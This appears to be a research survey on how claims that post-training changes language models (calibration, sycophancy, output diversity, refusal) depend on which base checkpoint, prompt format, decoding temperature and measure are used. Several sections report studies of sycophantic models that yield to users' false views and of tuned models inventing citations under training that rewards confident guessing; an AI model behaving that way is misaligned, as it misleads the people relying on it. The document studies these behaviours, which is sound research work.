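# Base versus Tuned Language Models: How Far Comparative Claims Depend on the Test

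## What base-versus-tuned claims say and what they assume

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Post-training is all later training, which turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. A tuned model is one that has had some post-training. Researchers often compare base and tuned models and conclude that post-training caused some property of the tuned one, such as overconfidence, flattery or answers that resemble each other. The most famous example is probably a plot in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and the tuned model's did not.

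A conclusion drawn from comparing a base model's score with a tuned model's also depends on which checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) served as the base, how the researcher worded the prompt, how the software sampled text from the models, and what the measure counted.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained Olmo 3, a family of open models, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A midtraining stage followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents.

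A base model continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base responding to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. A grader who searches for the name would pass both outputs, but one who wants a direct answer would fail the base model's.

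To produce text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The researcher chooses how to draw the token. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature makes the output more or less random. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The researcher can also read the probabilities directly, for example those of the letters A to D, which avoids the randomness of sampling. Lambert notes that this is more common in tests of pretrained models and that generated answers are standard after post-training, so scores for the two kinds of model often come from different kinds of test.

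Post-training has three main methods.

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example prompts with written answers. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the model learns to write replies and not users' questions.
- **Preference tuning** starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these marks, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the pairs directly and needs no reward model.
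- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model produces several attempts, a program gives 1 to a correct final answer or to code that passes its tests and 0 to anything else, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored 1.

RLVR depends heavily on the model's earlier training, because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed before SFT. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat.

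A tuned model also needs its input in a particular form, which a chat template supplies. The template turns a conversation into one string of tokens, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's and a final marker that opens the assistant's next turn. The markers differ even between models built on the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, shows two chat models built on Mistral-7B that use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. A base model may not work with any of these markers. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts.

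### Calibration, sycophancy and diversity

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. People who rely on a model need calibration to know which answers to check. Training may harm calibration. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and evaluation reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

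Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even false ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that sycophantic models misled novices in problem-solving, encouraged dependence, and increased extremism and overconfidence. The cause matters because it determines who is responsible and what needs fixing. The problem starts with what people reward if preference tuning is the cause, and with the developer's choice of training examples if SFT is. Yang and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly attributed sycophancy to preference tuning and rarely tested the stages before it.

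Output diversity is how much a model's outputs for the same prompt differ. A user who samples sixteen answers to a problem and takes the most common one gains little if all sixteen are the same. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) adds a second concern, that millions of people could get much the same reply to creative and value-laden questions.

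### The argument and its five premises

Suppose a developer trains a base model, applies SFT and then preference tuning, and publishes only the base and final checkpoints. A researcher asks each model a hundred questions, suggesting a wrong answer every time. The base model adopts the suggestion in 10 cases and the tuned model in 40, so the researcher concludes that preference tuning made the model sycophantic. Both scores are accurate and reproducible, but the unpublished SFT checkpoint adopts the suggestion in 45 cases. SFT caused the whole increase and preference tuning slightly reduced it, which is the opposite of what the researcher concluded.

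An unseen middle checkpoint is only one way for this to happen. To get from "the tuned model scores differently" to "post-training causes this", a researcher needs five premises:

1. The two checkpoints differ only by post-training.
2. The researcher questioned both in a way that suits them.
3. Differences in decoding do not produce the result.
4. The measure tracks the property that the claim names.
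5. This pair of models stands for post-training in general.

"Base" suggests a model trained only on natural text, but this is doubtful for recent models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining, so some of what people credit to post-training was there before it began. Newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may also have been trained on text written by other models, which is why *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. On the tuned side, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compares Meta's base and tuned models, and its appendix acknowledges that the contrast combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and format optimization. Meta releases no checkpoints from in between, so the result supports a claim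 about post-training as a whole but not about RLHF in particular.

**The prompt.** *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave 41 base and tuned models the same plain sentence-completion task, then acknowledged that this might handicap the tuned ones, which had been trained to answer questions. A follow-up therefore retested 21 tuned models with their own chat templates. But giving each model its own format can itself produce a difference. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates reduce the variety of meaning and topic in tuned models' output. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used a better design, running both base and tuned models with and without the template, which shows how much of a gap depends on the template.

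Sometimes no single prompt suits both the base and the tuned model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) needed models to write out numbered steps so that the experimenters could tamper with them. The tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B did this reliably and the base did not, so the planned comparison could not separate the effects of tuning from those of the step-by-step format. Prompt effects can be as large as the effect under study. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier work in which repairing a prompt template improved scores by more than reinforcement learning did.

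**Decoding.** The same study of written-out steps found that a DeepSeek reasoning model scored below its public figures on grade-school mathematics. Three prompt formats, tested on 100 questions, all gave accuracies between 38% and 44%, which ruled out the prompt as the cause. The study attributed the gap to greedy decoding, since the public figures came from sampling at a temperature of 0.6. That explanation is plausible, but it was reached by elimination. Decoding also complicates base-versus-tuned comparisons because the two models may have different recommended settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers of the Olmo 3 base model recommend 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison controlled, but it also moves the base model away from its usual setting and makes its text less varied.

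Whether post-training makes a model more sycophantic can depend on which behaviour is measured. Yang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on several published sycophancy benchmarks. On one, which counts how often a model drops a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects, the rate fell from 78.4% in the base model to 67.9% in the final model. On another, which counts how often the model sides with an opinion the user has stated, the rate rose from 71.6% to 93.5%. The measured effect of a single training stage also varies. DPO added 3.3 points on the first benchmark and 2.2 on the second, but on the measure in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), it more than doubled the rate for a model of the same family and size.

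Few developers release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and those who do follow different recipes. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models but could follow only three of them stage by stage. OLMo 2 goes through SFT, DPO, then RLVR, while the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Three lines of training branch off from the Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without SFT. "The effect of post-training" may therefore be a different quantity for each recipe.

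Even within one recipe, the stages can have opposite effects. The developers' report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), states that reinforcement learning shortened the 70-billion-parameter model's replies from 367 to 253 tokens on average, and DPO then lengthened them to 495. The models with open checkpoints are also mostly small, and the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their full recipes. This premise is the hardest to support, and a careful study can do little more than name the models it tested.

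### Changing one choice at a time

A sensitivity analysis tests how much a result depends on such choices. The researcher changes one of them (the comparison model, the prompt, the decoding or the measure), keeps the others fixed, and checks first whether the difference between the tuned and base models keeps its sign, then whether it keeps its size. Changing one choice at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination, so researchers use specification curves, which plot the result under every reasonable combination.

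The idea is standard in medical statistics. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) proposes three criteria for deciding whether a re-analysis is worth running. It should address the same question as the main analysis, it should be able to give a different result, and if the results differ, there should be some doubt about which to believe.

All three tests also apply to comparisons of language models. Changing the temperature fails the second test when the measure is multiple-choice accuracy. It divides the logits by a positive number, which preserves their order, so it cannot change which of four answer letters is most probable, and an unchanged score is no evidence of robustness. A run in which the base model writes gibberish fails the third test, since nobody would believe it over a run with a readable prompt. Comparisons of language models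 fail the first test most often, usually by changing the measure. *The estimands framework*, a primer on trial statistics, states that a different answer to a different question gives no indication of robustness.

Three outcomes are therefore worth keeping apart.

The same SFT checkpoint can look better or worse on the same benchmark depending on which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SmolLM3, a small open model, dropped correct answers after an objection 65.9% of the time as a base model and 53.4% of the time after SFT, so SFT appears to have reduced the fault. But the checkpoint from the end of midtraining, directly before SFT, dropped them 24.5% of the time. Compared with that checkpoint, SFT more than doubled the rate.

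A claim that tuning increases agreement with a reference ranking of answers can hold across prompt formats even when the size of the increase does not. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) scored Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on this agreement, first with a plain prompt and then with the chat template. The tuned model scored higher than its base at every model size with both prompts, but for two of the tuned models, the margin by which they favoured the reference's choice was much larger with the template.

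The claim can also split into two claims about different properties. On Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning by the distance between numerical representations of the outputs, and variety of wording by counting distinct word sequences. For stories from the reasoning model, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Both results can be true, but the word "diversity" alone is too imprecise to describe them.

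A difference that survives every such change is still a difference between checkpoints, and identifying its cause takes another kind of experiment. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve checkpoints and found that invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi then held the weights fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invention in tuned checkpoints and lowered it in the three original base models, and the two changes differed by 47.8 points. A fourth base model, added later, also invented more when asked. Within any one checkpoint, the request clearly caused the change, but this doesn't explain why tuned checkpoints respond to it as they do. Training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, or the models may have learned to supply whatever the user asks for. Naboulsi concludes that telling these explanations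 apart would require changing the reward during training, not just comparing finished checkpoints.

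## Which model counts as the base

To measure what post-training did to a model, a researcher needs the checkpoint where post-training began. A tuned model's strict base is a checkpoint trained only to predict the next token, on text that neither comes from an AI assistant nor imitates one. The developer must also have started the tuned model's post-training from these exact weights, so that post-training is the only difference between them.

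Few recent pairs of models meet both conditions, partly because developers order the stages of training differently. Ettinger and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on long documents before midtraining, while Alibaba did so after midtraining for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The developers of GLM 4.5 waited until after SFT. The last GLM checkpoint before post-training therefore lacks the ability to handle long documents, which has nothing to do with being an assistant, and anyone who simply compared that checkpoint with the final model would attribute the ability to post-training.

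### The text-davinci-002 misattribution

In November 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had done the work at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, using the term for a drastic bias towards particular completions. Janus compared davinci, the GPT-3 base model that OpenAI offered to programmers, with text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions. Even at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 answered "are bugs real?" almost identically every time, saying that there is no one answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 the output soon became incoherent. Janus concluded that tuning had done more than lower the effective temperature, and named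 RLHF as the cause in the post's original title.

OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, eleven days later, and recalled discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. OpenAI's own announcement made the mistake easy. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents RLHF as the core technique behind OpenAI's new models and announces that they are now the default for programmers, but a footnote adds that the deployed versions use a "similar but slightly different training method".

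OpenAI later named the method FeedME in its model index for researchers. Readers reported in the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that it was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Human preferences determined which examples were used, but the model was trained only to imitate them.

RLHF may still have contributed indirectly to text-davinci-002's narrowness. One reader asked Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, which models had written the highly rated outputs used to train it. Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, but if some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied a narrowness that RLHF had produced in them.

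The comparison probably also used the wrong base. Janus writes in a footnote to *Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 was more likely tuned from code-davinci-002, a model with additional pretraining, than from davinci. The error made little difference to the random-number result, because the two candidates usually gave very similar predictions. Janus could check this only because OpenAI still offered both models.

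A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not show the preference for 97. The post compared the models on two of Janus's prompts and two new ones written as computer sessions, and found that the base did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the tuned models. The post first used davinci as the base and changed to code-davinci-002 after readers objected.

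Janus had also described a story in which the narrator kept walking out early, and took this as a sign of collapse. In the follow-up, six of davinci's ten completions included a departure. This is weak evidence that the base shares the habit, because the temperature was only 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive. One commenter objected to the measure itself, because a model can have many choices for its next token and still end all its stories the same way. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poems.

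The observations about text-davinci-002 have held up better than the explanation for them. Both posts rely on a few models whose training data OpenAI did not publish, so neither could isolate the effect of RLHF, even after the names and methods were corrected.

### Assistant data before post-training

The davinci comparison failed the condition on ancestry. Olmo 3's ancestry is well documented, but its base model fails the condition on data because its midtraining included instructions and reasoning traces. Tülu 3's SFT examples made up 1.1% of the midtraining mix, and Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, made up another 5%.

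Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining on an intermediate version of the mix with and without the instructions and traces, keeping the total token count the same. Including the instructions and traces raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. That gain would count as part of the base in a base-versus-tuned comparison, although the same examples would count as post-training if the developer had used them one stage later.

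Whether assistant-style examples in a base model's training data spoil a comparison depends on the claim. If the claim is about the effect of SFT, the checkpoint directly before SFT is the right baseline, whatever data it was trained on. That checkpoint is too late for a claim about the effect of training a model as an assistant, because the comparison misses anything the model had already learned from assistant-style examples.

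Using the checkpoint from before midtraining creates another problem, because midtraining also changed much that has nothing to do with assistant data. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, then fell to 54.4 after the long-document stage. Any of these three checkpoints could be called "the base", and the choice changes the baseline score by as much as 36 points. A controlled run that removes only the assistant data is much more informative than any of the three, but it requires training a model rather than downloading one.

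A base model may handle chat templates badly even if its training included assistant data. In an early trial, Ettinger and colleagues left the chat markers in the instruction examples. The model kept printing the markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. The researchers therefore removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines, so the Olmo 3 base was trained on more than a million Tülu 3 examples without the markers used with tuned models.

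Assistant data doesn't always make a base model behave like an assistant. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that Olmo 3 began yielding to users much more when instruction data was introduced in midtraining. Apertus v1 8B also had instruction-style sources in its pretraining mix, but it yielded little until SFT. Researchers therefore have to test a base model's behaviour rather than infer it from a list of its training data.

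Developers now use tuned models to prepare training text for new base models. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning traces. Alibaba did something similar earlier for Qwen2.5. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Qwen2.5 report as stating that tuned Qwen2 models filtered and balanced the pretraining data and that two of them wrote some of it.

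A tuned model that filters documents changes which human texts the new base sees, while one that writes documents also supplies the words the base learns to predict. By learning to predict those words, the base can acquire habits from another model's post-training before it has had any of its own. Its tuned version may then differ little from it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the habits come from ordinary human text. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of their five base models to follow misleading cues about as readily as tuned models do, but they compared finished checkpoints and so could not test it.

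People post chatbot conversations online, where a crawler can collect them. A developer can report exactly how much of an instruction dataset such as Flan went into a training mix, but pasted chatbot replies usually carry no label, so their share is much harder to estimate. The date of the text gives a rough guide. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and one of the web collections in Olmo 3's midtraining came from a crawl that ran from September 2024 to June 2025, so it could include ChatGPT transcripts. Such transcripts would tend to make newer base models more like assistants, which could shrink the gap between base and tuned models from one generation to the next even if post-training stayed the same.

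### Lineages that branch and merge

The Allen Institute started SFT for Olmo 3's conversational model, Instruct, from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning model, Think, because this worked better. The average across ten benchmarks was 47.8 when training started from the Think checkpoint and 44.5 when it did not. Studies often treat a lineage as more direct, running from the base through SFT and preference tuning to the final model.

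Comparing a model with the base, rather than with the checkpoint its training started from, can reverse a conclusion about SFT. Karouzos and colleagues found that Instruct's SFT checkpoint had 38% less variety of meaning than the base, averaged over 15 tasks. The Think checkpoint from which this training started had 62% less than the base. Training on conversational examples therefore raised the variety from 38% to 62% of the base's level, although a comparison with the base alone would suggest that it reduced variety.

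Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources in the conversational data probably explains the recovery, but caution that the recovery also reflects retraining a model whose output had already narrowed. Applying conversational SFT directly to the base and then measuring diversity would help separate these explanations. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model this way for their head-start test, but used it to compare benchmark scores.

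The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base's variety of meaning. In the Think lineage, the reinforcement learning stage recovered 4% of the base's variety, while in the Instruct lineage it removed 5%. The training prompts also differed between lineages, so these differences can't be attributed to the starting checkpoint alone. Still, they show that the effect of reinforcement learning on diversity varies even within one model family.

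Researchers also cannot be sure whether a base model was trained on the benchmark problems if its developer has not published the midtraining data. Such training is one proposed reason why Qwen models improved even when researchers gave them spurious rewards. Ettinger and colleagues built RL-Zero partly to address this uncertainty. They removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and the earlier training data, and published both.

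A base model can also be an average of several sets of weights. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base, Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of two midtraining runs with different random seeds, and after the long-document stage they averaged the last three checkpoints. No single training run produced the resulting weights. The base can still be compared with its tuned descendants, because post-training started from the averaged model. But averaging complicates a study that tracks a property step by step through training, because some of the change may come from the averaging itself.

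### Several tuned models from one base

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned version, Llama 3.1 Instruct. Other developers post-trained the same base to make models such as Tülu 3 and Hermes 3. A single figure for the effect of post-training on Llama 3.1 therefore has to be an average over different recipes.

Huang and Cai used such families to test how similar models with the same base remain after tuning. They showed each model 240 short moral accounts, including one in which somebody bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict for it, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. They then tried to predict on which accounts each released model would yield most to disagreement.

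A model's own recent checkpoint was by far the best predictor of which questions it failed. The analysis of Tülu 3 8B first accounted for how readily a checkpoint changed its verdicts without any pressure. The model's own checkpoint from after preference tuning then removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model with the same base but different post-training removed 19%. For the six released models in the main comparison, the base removed at most 15%. Two models from one base can therefore have similar average scores and still fail on different questions.

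The averages can also move in opposite directions. In the same tests, Olmo 3 7B Instruct abandoned its verdict under pressure less often than the base did, and Think abandoned it more often. Averaging the two changes would partly cancel them and hide that they went in opposite directions.

Most comparisons do not hold the base fixed in this way. Gupta and colleagues tested five base models, each with its developer's own tuned version. They used the tuned model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, for both models in a pair, so that both received exactly the same input. This is a good way to find out whether a pattern recurs across companies, but each base has only one tuning recipe. If tuning has a larger effect in one family than in another, researchers cannot tell from this design whether the base or the recipe is responsible. To find out, they would need to apply several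 recipes to one base and, ideally, one recipe to several bases.

Adding more tuned models also provides less evidence than it would if the models were independent, because developers borrow from each other. For example, Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data reuses prompts from Tülu 3 and contains answers written by GPT-4.1. A property shared by many tuned models may therefore come from a few popular datasets rather than from post-training itself. An average over recipes also includes only those that developers chose to publish, and there is no particular reason to expect these to be typical.

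### Which base models researchers can test

The fullest releases come from a small group of open projects. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's base models, training data and intermediate checkpoints, and Ettinger and colleagues list Stanford's Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as others that publish their data. By 2026, Huang and Cai could study 741 public checkpoints from ten model families, 504 of them from pretraining.

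Companies that publish weights but not their training data are less consistent about releasing base models. Google, Mistral and IBM have all released base models that Ettinger and colleagues could test against Olmo 3. Alibaba released a base for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 but not for the 32-billion-parameter one. Researchers studying how post-training changed the larger model therefore have to use a smaller or older base, which fails the ancestry condition.

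OpenAI has withdrawn the models in the text-davinci-002 dispute. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002. OpenAI then announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would replace davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, and that requests for davinci would go automatically to a new base model, davinci-002. An old davinci experiment rerun after that date would therefore have used a different base model under the same name.

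In May 2026, OpenAI's product page still listed the replacement, *davinci-002*, and described it as a base model without instruction training. Its knowledge cutoff is September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release, so its training data probably contains few chatbot transcripts. The early cutoff also makes it a poor stand-in for the base model of any current OpenAI model.

Access to a newer OpenAI base model would not show what it was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. For its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". That information could include conversations with earlier assistants, and OpenAI does not say in this description at which stage of training it used such data.

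Outside researchers can measure how a closed model behaves and how its behaviour changes between releases, but they cannot measure how it differs from its base without access to that base. They depend on comparisons that the developer chooses to publish, such as OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4, and cannot repeat these with another prompt or measure. Using another company's base model as a substitute is risky, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models have given conflicting results on sycophancy. Evidence from Olmo 3 or Llama can suggest what post-training did to a closed model, but only the developer can check whether the data and recipe are similar enough to support the inference.

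## What it means to test two models under the same conditions

Whether a test of a base model and a tuned model is fair depends on what the researcher chooses to hold equal. The same prompt may suit one model better than the other, and at the same temperature, the base model's output can be twice as random as the tuned model's.

### Three rules for choosing the prompts

When both models receive exactly the same prompt, the test shows how post-training changed the response to that prompt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gave each base model the same prompt as its RL-trained counterpart, including any chat markers. A systematic difference in the outputs then comes from the weights, but it might not appear with another prompt.

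Researchers can also leave the chat template out for both models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which condenses a model's behaviour into a vector to work out which models are related, recommends this for comparisons between base and tuned models. Dropping the template improved its predictions by 1 to 3%. That is a good reason to drop it when identifying related models, but a weaker one when studying what post-training changed, because plain prompts may make related models easier to recognise by hiding some of the change.

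One approach is to give each model its input in its native format, the form that suits its training, so the test shows how the two differ in normal use. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) asked tuned models a direct question, inside the chat template if they had one, and gave base models a statement to complete. The gap between the models then reflects the wording and the template as well as the weights. A model's native format also does not always produce its best results. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the chat template lowered mathematics accuracy on all six models it tested.

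The researcher searches separately for the prompt that gets the highest score from each model, which tests what each is able to do. The score is only a lower bound on that ability, because a better prompt may exist. The search also has to be equally thorough for both models.

These rules can give different results for the same pair of models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a tuned checkpoint's average score in the base model's format differed from its score in the chat template. If a gap between the models appears only in their native formats, the template or the wording contributes to it. If the gap disappears when each model gets its best prompt, the base model already had the ability, but the usual prompt didn't elicit it.

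### Helping a base model to answer

A base model continues text, so the researcher has to write text that an answer would naturally continue. Few-shot examples do this by putting several solved problems before the new one. An answer prefix supplies the first words of the reply, such as "The answer is". The researcher may also need a stop text, which ends the output when the model starts to write another problem.

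*BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing base models that combines few-shot examples with a stop text. The usual prompt told the model that it was an expert, asked it to reason step by step and specified a format for the final answer. The new prompt instead gave solved examples first, labelling each problem "Problem:" and each answer "Solution:", and the output was cut off when the model wrote the next "Problem:".

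Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, averaged 4.48 on five mathematics benchmarks and one logic benchmark with the usual prompt, and 36.88 with the simple layout and examples. Adding examples to the usual prompt raised the average only to 12.06, and using the simple layout without examples raised it to 15.78, so the two changes worked much better together. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 44.34 to 55.35. This fits the evidence that its pretraining data already included text from tuned models, although BOSE did not test this explanation.

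The base model solved more problems with the new prompt, and better formatting explains only a small part of the gain. Luan and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers, to catch correct ones that the scoring software had missed. On CMath, a set of Chinese school problems, the judge raised Llama-3.1-8B's score with the usual prompt only from 20.58 to 22.67. With the new prompt, the model scored 53.91 under the same judge.

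The new prompt also helped base scores predict tuned scores. Across six Llama pairs, the rank correlation between base and tuned scores, which is 1 when the two orders match, rose from 0.412 to 0.778. On 16 of the researchers' own checkpoints, it rose only from 0.073 to 0.261. But the tuned models kept the usual prompt throughout. If a better prompt would have helped them too, comparing their scores with the improved base scores understates what post-training added.

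Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, applied the same prompt search to base and tuned models. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the input instead of written instructions. The researchers froze each model's weights and trained ten of these vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from each benchmark. Across seven models and seven datasets, soft prompts worked much better than ordinary prompts with or without examples, and some tuned models improved too.

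In a blog post of the same title, Erkan shows why ordinary scoring can underrate a base model. When asked how many seashells a girl had, the model correctly calculated 16, but then repeated the question and printed 8. Soft prompts produced the smallest gap between base and tuned scores. They raised the share of answers in the right format to between 90 and 100%, while the share that were correct regardless of format stayed flat. This is good evidence that the soft prompts taught the format and not the subject, at least in such a short training run.

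Tuned models may need an answer prefix too, if the researcher wants to compare probabilities at a fixed point in the reply. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that models gave to every number when asked for a random integer. The base models saw two worked examples and then "A:", while the tuned models used their chat templates with the reply already started as "Answer: ". Without this prefix, a tuned model could start its reply with something other than a number. In its default template, Qwen3-0.6B began with a reasoning marker 99.97% of the time, which left almost no probability for a number.

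A prefix can also fail. Given "Answer: ", Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never stopped after a bare number, so Ansari left it out of the comparison. Reporting how often each model gives a usable answer, as Ansari does, lets readers check whether the prompt suited both models.

### Refusal in base models

The prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses harmful requests. There is no best prompt for testing this, because a higher refusal rate does not mean the measurement is better.

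Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only during post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to a tuned version of each. The base models refused 48% on average and the tuned models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing everything.

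The three base models received different formats. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its tuned version's chat template. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense in its template, so the researchers changed the labels slightly. For LLaMA 1 7B, they kept the user and assistant labels but removed an opening description of a helpful, polite assistant, to avoid prompting the base model to act like one.

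That description can greatly change how often a base model refuses. A comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with the labels alone and 100% with the description added. Some of these refusals were statements that the model did not understand or could not do the task. The measured effect of post-training on refusal could therefore be large or zero, depending on whether the base model's prompt includes this description.

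Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact refusal rates. Their more general conclusion, that base models sometimes refuse, is much safer to rely on. Chatbot transcripts in the training data can't fully explain these refusals, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT.

### What temperature can and cannot undo

If a model gives token i the logit z_i, then at temperature T the software samples that token with probability

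p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

The sum in the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so p_i is proportional to exp(z_i/T). Changing the temperature from 1 to T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

Suppose a base model gives three options, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Post-training then multiplies every logit by 2.5, which is called sharpening by a factor of 2.5. The probabilities become proportional to 0.5^2.5, 0.3^2.5 and 0.2^2.5, or about 0.177, 0.049 and 0.018. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are about 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07. Sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 2.5 divides the logits by 2.5, which restores the base probabilities exactly. This correction also matters for calibration.

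Now suppose that post-training also swaps A and B. No temperature can restore the base, because temperature never changes the order of the options.

| Option | Base | Sharpened | Sharpened, at T = 2.5 | Sharpened and swapped | Sharpened and swapped, at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

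At T = 2.5 the swapped model is exactly as random as the base model, but B is still its most likely option. Raising the temperature further moves the probabilities of all three options closer to one third but never makes A the most likely.

Such changes of order are common in Ansari's data. For a random integer between 1 and 30, the most probable number differed between the base and tuned models in 12 of 15 pairs. Some of these changes mean little, because several base models spread their probability almost evenly. The change is clearer for Qwen3-1.7B. The base model's most probable number was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model chose 15 with a probability of 0.993 and almost never chose 17. The two models had different prompts, which may account for part of the change.

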